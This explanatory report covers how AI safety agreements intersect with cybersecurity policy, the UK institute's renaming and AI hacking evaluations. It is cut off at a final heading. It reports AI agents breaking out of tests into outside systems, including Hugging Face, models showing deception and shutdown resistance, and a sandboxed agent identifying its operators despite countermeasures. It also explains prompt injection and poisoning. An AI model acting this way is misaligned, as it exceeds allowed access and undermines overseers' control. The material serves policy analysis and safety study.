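# How AI safety agreements relate to cybersecurity policy

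## AI safety agreements, cyber policy and the points where they meet

An AI safety agreement is a declaration, voluntary commitment, memorandum or accord in which states or companies promise to limit the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cyber policy is the set of laws, standards, agencies and international norms that protect computer systems and govern attacks on them. Cyber policy is decades older, and much of it is binding law. The AI agreements mostly date from 2023 or later, and most are voluntary. Since 2025, governments and companies have increasingly tied the two together, mostly for practical reasons. The best models can now find and exploit software flaws, anyone who steals a copy of a model can use it, and developers have disclosed that some of their models entered other people's systems without being asked to.

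### Kinds of agreement

Declarations between states are the loosest kind of AI safety agreement. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement on frontier AI. The signatories resolved to cooperate, support research and meet again, but none took on a duty that an inspector could check.

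In a company commitment, developers publicly promise governments to do specific things. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made such a commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A testing memorandum is a narrower agreement between one developer and one government body on how government testers get access to a model. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed such memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute has since been renamed twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

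President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. US government documents have called AI "super intelligence", or "SI", since that autumn. The terms refer to the same technology, so "AI" can be used for both.

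### The instruments of cyber policy

Cyber policy has no single statute or treaty at its centre. Most of it runs through six instruments:

- Duties on essential services. Governments require the operators of power grids, waterworks, hospitals and the like to manage cyber risk under a regulator's eye. The European Union does so through its NIS2 Directive of 2022, the United Kingdom through regulations of 2018.
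- Incident reporting. An operator that suffers a serious breach must tell an authority quickly, so that the authority can help and can warn others. NIS2 allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification.
- Vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. By custom, a researcher who finds one tells the maker privately, gives it time to write a repair, and publishes afterwards. Many companies pay for such reports ("bug bounties").
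- Product security rules, which put the burden on the maker instead of the buyer. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, manufacturers must design connected products securely and supply security updates for them.
- Computer-crime law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the UK Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make unauthorised access to a computer an offence.
- Norms between states. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations proposed eleven voluntary norms, for instance that a state should not knowingly damage another state's critical infrastructure by cyber means. The General Assembly called on members to follow them. No court enforces them.

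These instruments rely on there being an identifiable party behind each event: an operator to regulate, a manufacturer to hold responsible, an intruder to prosecute or a state to blame. Frontier AI fits some of these instruments well and others badly.

### Safety, security and "AI security"

Safety concerns harm from any cause, including accidents, while security concerns harm from an adversary. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, explains the difference through ordinary usage in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), its comment on the renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. It says people speak of safety in aviation, where a machine may be faulty, and of security at airports, where they fear attack. Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both, so anyone who translates an agreement between China and an English-speaking country has to choose between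 the two English words.

If a model that controls the pumps at a waterworks opens the wrong valve because its training never covered a flood, that is a safety failure. If it opens the same valve because an outsider fed it doctored instructions, that is a security failure. The resulting flood is the same, but preventing each failure takes different work. Safety engineers test the system under unusual conditions, while security engineers try to anticipate what a clever attacker would do next and tend to keep some of their conclusions secret.

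The Center for AI Policy objected that a government concerned only with misuse is like an aviation authority that checks the pilot and ignores the aircraft. The comparison is partly fair, but it makes preventing misuse and checking the model itself sound more separate than they are. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's civilian cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, issued in 2023 with its US counterpart CISA and others, treats cybersecurity as a precondition of safety. That seems right, because an attacker who can alter a model can undo whatever its developer did to make it safe. But security is not enough to make a model safe, since a model that no outsider can alter may still make a dangerous mistake, such as opening the wrong valve.

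"AI security" is a more ambiguous term, because people use it for three different activities. The first is protecting AI systems from attack, which is the subject of the guidelines by the NCSC and its partners. Their examples include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. The second is using AI for attack or defence, for instance to find vulnerabilities in a browser. The third is preventing the theft of models, which in practice means guarding their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

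Work on one of these does little for the others. A developer can lock its weights in a vault, and a hospital that uses the model to sort its email is no better protected against a message with hidden instructions. The remedies differ too. A programmer can usually repair an ordinary software flaw with new code, whereas Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that models fail in probabilistic ways which traditional security methods were never designed to handle. He recommended firm limits on what an AI agent can reach, so that a failure does less damage. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools and does more than answer questions.)

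Officials direct budgets and attention according to which meaning of "security" they have in mind. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026), Kertai and Castro criticized Washington for concentrating on risks inside AI systems and doing little about AI tools that break into other systems. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order with "Security" in its title. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes its aims as hardening information systems, protecting intellectual property from theft and building up AI-enabled capabilities. That list does not mention resistance to prompt injection by name.

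### Where a model enters cyber policy

A model can be a tool of attack or defence, an asset to steal, or the source of an intrusion that nobody ordered.

AI models were used as tools for finding software vulnerabilities before the alarm of 2026. Meserole listed an AI agent that found and patched a vulnerability in the database SQLite in 2024, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that used models to find 15 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the maker) in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep system, which had found about 20 by that summer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. As an example, Kertai and Castro cite a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers specialise in security, that let an attacker crash any machine running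 it by connecting to it.

Meserole concluded that all this follows a long trend and should have surprised nobody. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, which six large developers fund, and a steady trend suits his recommendation that policymakers build on existing voluntary channels. His cases come from different teams working on different software, so they are better evidence that the ability existed in each year than of how fast it grew. There is little dispute that the same ability can help both attackers and defenders, and that a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it.

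Attackers can steal a model by taking its weights or by querying its public interface often enough to reconstruct what it does. The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and its partners cover both methods. Developers now worry a good deal about distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Meserole warned that the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because any promise a developer makes to restrict a dangerous model depends on nobody else having a copy.

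Intrusions that nobody ordered are the newest of these cases and the hardest to fit into existing policy. An AI agent told to solve a hacking exercise on a closed network might find a way out and break into a stranger's server to look for the answer. For the stranger, this is a breach like any other, but its cause is a safety failure because no adversary attacked, and none of the usual meanings of "AI security" quite covers it. Computer-crime law is also hard to apply, since a prosecutor under the UK Act must show that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. US agencies have called such events control incidents since October 2026. By then, the signatories of the White House Accord had already promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and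 Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

### The first links, 2023 to 2024

AI safety agreements have covered cybersecurity from the start. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that seven US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted in July 2023. Three of the commitments use methods taken directly from cyber policy.

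The companies promised to red-team their systems, with testers playing the attacker, and to examine whether a system can help someone discover vulnerabilities, exploit them or run a cyber operation. The commitments add that such capabilities might have defensive uses and might belong in a product. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights by limiting access to staff who need it, running an insider-threat programme and keeping the weights in a secure environment. Finally, they promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report problems, including "unsafe behaviors", which extended vulnerability disclosure from flaws in code to what a model does.

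The wording is more concrete than in most documents of this type, but it has two weaknesses. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so they initially covered nothing the public could use. For insider threats, the standard was the protection each company already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security practices had a low standard to meet. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

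Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pre-release tests as "security testing", although the July text had placed them under the heading "Safety". Officials were already using the two words loosely before any institute changed its name.

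The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 and 2 November 2023 and brought in states, including China and the United States. The signatories identified cybersecurity and biotechnology as domains of special concern and attributed the danger to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", which covers both security and safety. The declaration contains nothing more on cyber matters, such as stolen weights, incident reporting or vulnerability repair, and it left each country to build its own policies.

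Later that month the cybersecurity agencies supplied some of the missing detail in joint guidelines. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, by Claire W of the NCSC's cyber policy staff, presents them as following on from the Bletchley summit and building on the US company commitments. The NCSC, CISA and 21 other agencies put their names to the guidelines, including the US National Security Agency and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. No Chinese agency did. China had been able to sign the summit's declaration about shared risk, but the practical advice on defending systems circulated among security services that already worked together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), a law firm's commentary, likewise connects CISA's AI plans of that month with a US effort to align AI governance with allies.

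The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. They advise providers to consider how an attacker might corrupt or copy the system, check the components they buy, and publish cryptographic fingerprints of model files so that customers can detect tampering. Providers should also assume that some incidents will happen and plan for them, and give outside researchers permission to look for vulnerabilities and report them. The guidelines are meant for providers of any AI system, mostly those who build on somebody else's model, rather than for frontier developers in particular. The agencies excluded tests for safety or fairness from their advice.

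SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". Much of the advice fits that description, such as restricting access and keeping offline backups, which would suit any software company. The passages on prompt injection and on reconstructing a model through its interface are more specific to AI. The familiarity of the other advice may not be a defect, because Meserole was still arguing in 2026 that frontier AI, though new, does not require new security practices. The guidelines were not binding, but the UK government's later *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists them among its references.

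The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China. The sixteen signatories repeated the 2023 promise on unreleased weights almost word for word and added a stopping rule. Each company would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, publish them in a safety framework before the next summit in France, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Security for weights became one of the mitigations. On paper, a developer that could not protect a sufficiently dangerous model would have to stop work on it, which is a much stronger promise than treating the weights as a trade secret.

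The companies, however, set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. The explicit reference to cyber capabilities was also dropped. The text that AGORA holds mentions cybersecurity only as a way to protect weights, so a company could meet the commitments as written without setting any threshold for hacking ability. Twenty-seven nations agreed in Seoul that week to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* opens with biological and chemical weapons as its examples.

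None of these texts mentions a model that breaks into an outside system on its own. In the July 2023 commitments, the companies agreed to examine whether models could copy themselves, and the Bletchley signatories mentioned issues of control. The most practical precaution, in the NCSC guidelines, was to restrict what an AI component can do when it is able to change files or send output to other systems, and if necessary to add a fail-safe that does not depend on AI.

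## How governments moved from the word safety to the word security

When the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it used the word "safety" broadly. Its policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed misuse (such as cyberattacks and help with chemical weapons), harms to society (such as chatbots that give biased advice), and the chance that humanity loses control of advanced systems. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised work on everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025). Three years later, the institute had a new name and its US counterpart had changed names twice.

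### The British renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Earlier that week, the UK and the United States had refused to sign the communiqué of an AI summit in Paris. The British government said the communiqué lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

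Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP chairing the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most for national security. He also argued that the change matched what the public expects of such an institute, but gave no evidence for this.

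The remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. Kyle assured Onwurah that his department would deal with them through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

Loss of control remained a concern, although it fits awkwardly under "security" because it need not involve an attacker. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He had made the same point in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he listed how AI could "undermine human control" among the things the institute's scientists wanted to understand.

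Most of the additions concerned crime. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and one of its first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He said the institute was already working with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the NCSC, and would continue to do so.

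Muller, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, describes a longer process in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In her account, the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught British policymakers off guard, and they scrambled to fit AI into their existing cybersecurity frameworks. She also notes the confusion over terms that followed. Her own definitions illustrate it, since she classes protection against misuse as "AI safety", whereas Kyle classed it as "security".

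Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change" in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), a press release from his department, DSIT. A few paragraphs earlier, the same release had announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little on either subject. Kyle implied as much at Munich, where he described the staff, in the present tense, as people who were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article in the law and security publication Lawfare, calls the government's move backpedalling on the 2023 pledge. Both readings could be right, because the institute may have done little to fulfil the pledge before the government withdrew it.

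### What critics objected to

Several experts objected within the day. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that the largest internet platforms would end up deciding what data goes into AI models.

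Kyle answered that other programmes would handle bias, but he did not suggest that they would have the same access to models as UK AISI. UK AISI can test leading models before their public release because it has working relationships with the developers. The programmes Kyle named support technical fixes and good practice among organisations that use AI. The British public body best placed to find bias early in the most capable models is therefore no longer responsible for looking for it.

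The Center for AI Policy worried instead that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. It thought this left out malfunctions in systems that people will trust with more and more decisions, in electricity grids, financial markets or war. It added that AI models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. Kyle partly addressed these concerns in his speech that day and his later letter, both of which still listed human control. The letter also mentioned critical infrastructure, but he wrote nothing specific about models that are simply unreliable.

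Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the technology industry, thought the danger lay in how the renamed institute would handle security itself. She welcomed attention to the models' weaknesses, which can let an adversary extract sensitive training data, but feared that a superficial inspection would give these systems "a clean chit" for use in defence before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The government's press release on the renaming made that separation harder to believe in, because it also announced a new agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, on using AI for economic growth.

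The institute's later work is some evidence against her fear. In December 2025 it published its first public survey of two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) acknowledged, in the same sentence as it mentioned "huge strides", that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system in some way.

### Whether the research narrowed

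The introduction to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) suits the institute's new name. It describes the tests as covering areas critical to national security and public safety, and the report's headline subjects include hacking, chemistry and biology. But the report also covers human control of AI. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, quotes the report's finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving".

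In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced grants to 60 projects on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. New partners brought the fund's total to £27 million. The same week the institute began a partnership with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs to examine "societal implications" as well as security. In April it described methods for determining when and why models act against their users' intentions. It also reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its own research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

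All of this is safety research by the 2023 definition, and the AI Security Institute still calls itself the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research" on its website. The institute now describes its work on loss of control and alignment more narrowly, but its published research on these topics has not narrowed. Its remit on bias, however, did shrink.

A list of publications is weak evidence about priorities because it does not show how many people work on each subject, and because an institute that answers to ministers has reasons to describe its work in their terms. According to the AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, its interim director after the renaming, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

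### Washington and the G7 choose other words

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without adding "security". Kraus notes that the institute's new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". He traces the dislike of the word "safety" to a belief in some Republican circles that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz had accused an AI policy nonprofit that April of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship under President Biden. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risk.

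The complaint has some basis, as Kraus grants, because people do use "AI safety" for such subjects. The Center for AI Policy had also observed that the term had stretched to cover emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. Both governments were therefore dropping the same associations, though the British government ended up with the word "security" and the US government with "innovation".

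The G7, the group of seven large democratic economies, preferred the word "prosperity". In 2023 its members drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered tests for biological threats, investment in cybersecurity and checks for models that might replicate themselves. At their summit in Canada in June 2025, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, by Kraus's count, never uses the word "safety". The only dangers it mentions are strain on power grids and the risk that some people miss out on the technology, and it leaves out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons.

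The word count alone is weak evidence, because a statement about prosperity will naturally focus on prosperity. The comparison with earlier years is stronger evidence, because G7 texts in 2023 and 2024 usually discussed risks alongside benefits. Kraus names the Trump administration as the main cause of the shift, along with competition with China, lobbying and the evident commercial success of AI. He adds that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, well before Trump's election, partly to protect its start-up Mistral. He also lists work that continued, including joint testing by several national institutes and an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes.

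Other bodies changed their names too. By February 2026, the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States had announced in 2024, was using the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes neither "safety" nor "security". In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations it had convened to support the institute's work.

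That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the renamed centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could let politics alter the centre's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it money and influence.

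The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those assessments, outsiders cannot check whether the centre's research narrowed along with its name, whereas the British institute has a public record.

### Mythos and the Five Eyes statement

The switch from "safety" to "security" required very little of anyone outside the institutes until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it could exploit zero-days. The AI Security Institute tested the model and reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

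Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, quickly responded to the result with an open letter to businesses across the country. The letter cited the institute's evaluation, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported that the letter called on company boards to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority". Computing's headline still used the institute's old name more than a year after the renaming. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, warned of cyber risks to the financial system as a whole.

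Ministers had urged boards to take responsibility for cyber risk before, but the letter gave a new reason. A government laboratory had tested one named model, and ministers used the result to tell every company in the country what to do. A similar letter about loss of control is hard to imagine, because a retailer or a hospital could do little about it. By contrast, everyone who runs a computer system can improve its defences, and the security agencies already had the advice and the channels to deliver it.

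Not everyone agreed that the threat was urgent. The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned against overstating the immediate danger, since earlier AI tools had prompted similar warnings, but he agreed that the steady spread of hacking ability was a good reason for organisations to review their defences. UK AISI stressed that it had tested Mythos under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions to attack and access to the target systems already provided. A real intruder would not have that access or those controlled conditions.

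In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a rare joint statement that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. The Kenyan analysis *The Five Eyes AI Warning Marks a Shift From Innovation Policy* (TechTrendsKE, 2026) reports that the agencies addressed business leaders as much as governments. They asked organisations to treat cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack, as a core duty of their leaders rather than leave it to technical specialists.

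The agencies announced no new rules, but TechTrendsKE expects governments to move towards audits, security tests and limits on access for the most capable models. It compares these measures with the controls on advanced computer chips. The agencies asked for action from the organisations that an attacker might target, whereas in Seoul two years earlier, governments had asked the companies that build frontier AI to set limits on their own models. Political scientists would see the statement's tone, with its short deadline and appeal to national security, as a sign of securitization.

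### "Safety" and "human control" return

British ministers were still talking about AI in terms of security in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned, warning that the race towards self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". A colleague, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. When questioned in Parliament, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said that AI "poses risks to our national security" but might also help keep the country safer. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office describing Britain as "a world leader in AI security".

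Others had already gone back to the word "safety". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, Onwurah asked the government what this meant for the country's "AI safety framework" and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones called for a treaty with a "safety first approach". That month several heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in *We must pressure AI companies*, demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involved.

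Burnham's own change came on 30 November, and his source was the institute that Kyle had renamed. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November, and the government published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. They told him that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. In their central judgement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI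 committee* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, they also warned that the signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

Part of the evidence for this came from cyber tests. The institute measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete on its own. In its December 2025 survey, that length was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports. So a measurement made for security purposes ended up supporting an argument about safety, though only half of that argument. Longer hacking tasks show that models can do more without direction, but not how well people will be able to supervise them. The directors call the conclusion "highly uncertain", which seems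 right.

Burnham's wording went further than the letter's. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an account from his office, 10 Downing Street, says he promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, aiming for a planned "Manchester Compact". He named four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

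Only the last of these mentions an adversary. For two years, official British statements had mostly started with hackers, fraudsters or terrorists and added loss of control towards the end. Burnham reversed that order, putting loss of control first.

Burnham still treated AI as a security issue. An attack the previous week had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. His office was more cautious, saying that the attack's speed and nature suggested this. The announcement also included a review of every department's cyber defences, a bill to toughen the rules for essential services, and £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute kept "Security" in its name, and its remit still did not include bias.

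The US government did not follow the UK. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, via WSOC-TV, 2026) contrasts Burnham's speech with a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In the UK, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that AI developers were unlikely to open their models to inspection voluntarily, and that the country should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

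## Testing models for hacking ability

UK AISI's directors cited the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone as part of their evidence when they warned Burnham that AI might outpace human oversight. To measure this, testers give a model a task with a clear end point, some tools and a limited amount of computing, then let it try several times and count how often it succeeds. The choice of task, tools, computing limit and number of attempts affects the result, so anyone basing a rule on the figure has to know what the testers chose.

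### From puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which come from hacking competitions. The model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The model either finds the flag or it doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. UK AISI sorts its exercises into four levels, from non-expert to expert, and averages the results of several runs because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

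According to DSIT, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many steps across many machines. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised them as unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring. UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

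One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup in which the model runs as an agent with the usual tools of a professional security tester. It can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the software condenses the record of its work when that gets too long. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets credit for its progress.

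In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range called The Last Ones. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems. A newer version of the model completed both ranges within weeks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute then built harder ranges, and in December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy.

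| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth was cut short) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

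Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. At the 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ less on The Last Ones than their results in the table. Partial progress is more informative here. The first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Zero Energy results are much firmer, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true rate of at least 74 per cent.

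Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find. The model received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research department's systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

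The five-hour run in Engadget's headline was the fastest of the 12 and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. For policy, the cost may matter as much as the success rate, because almost any criminal can afford $168.

### The cyber time horizon

Success rates on different tests are hard to compare over the years, so UK AISI also converts them into a length of time. It assigns each of its narrower tasks the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The institute then uses a model's successes and failures to work out the model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

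Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would probably succeed at four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the test.

AISI estimates how quickly the horizons of the best models double by fitting an exponential curve to them. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate covers progress since late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Progress was faster still with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off jump.

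The doubling time matters a great deal when a rule uses a fixed threshold. Suppose today's horizon is 16 minutes, and a government decides that special duties will apply once a model's horizon is eight times as long, or 128 minutes. Models will reach that threshold after three doublings, which take 24 months if the doubling time is eight months and about 14 months if it is 4.7. If parliament needs 18 months to pass the law, the duties will be in place six months before models reach the threshold in the first case and about four months after in the second.

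UK AISI tested whether its estimate depended on any one model by leaving out single models. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the threshold 12 to 15 months away. METR, a non-profit that measures software engineering rather than hacking, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The institute's revision of its estimate between November and February made a bigger difference, moving the date forward by ten months. The institute warns that the curve is neither a forecast nor a law. A legislator would do better to require regular review of the threshold than to trust any one doubling time.

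### How companies turn results into levels

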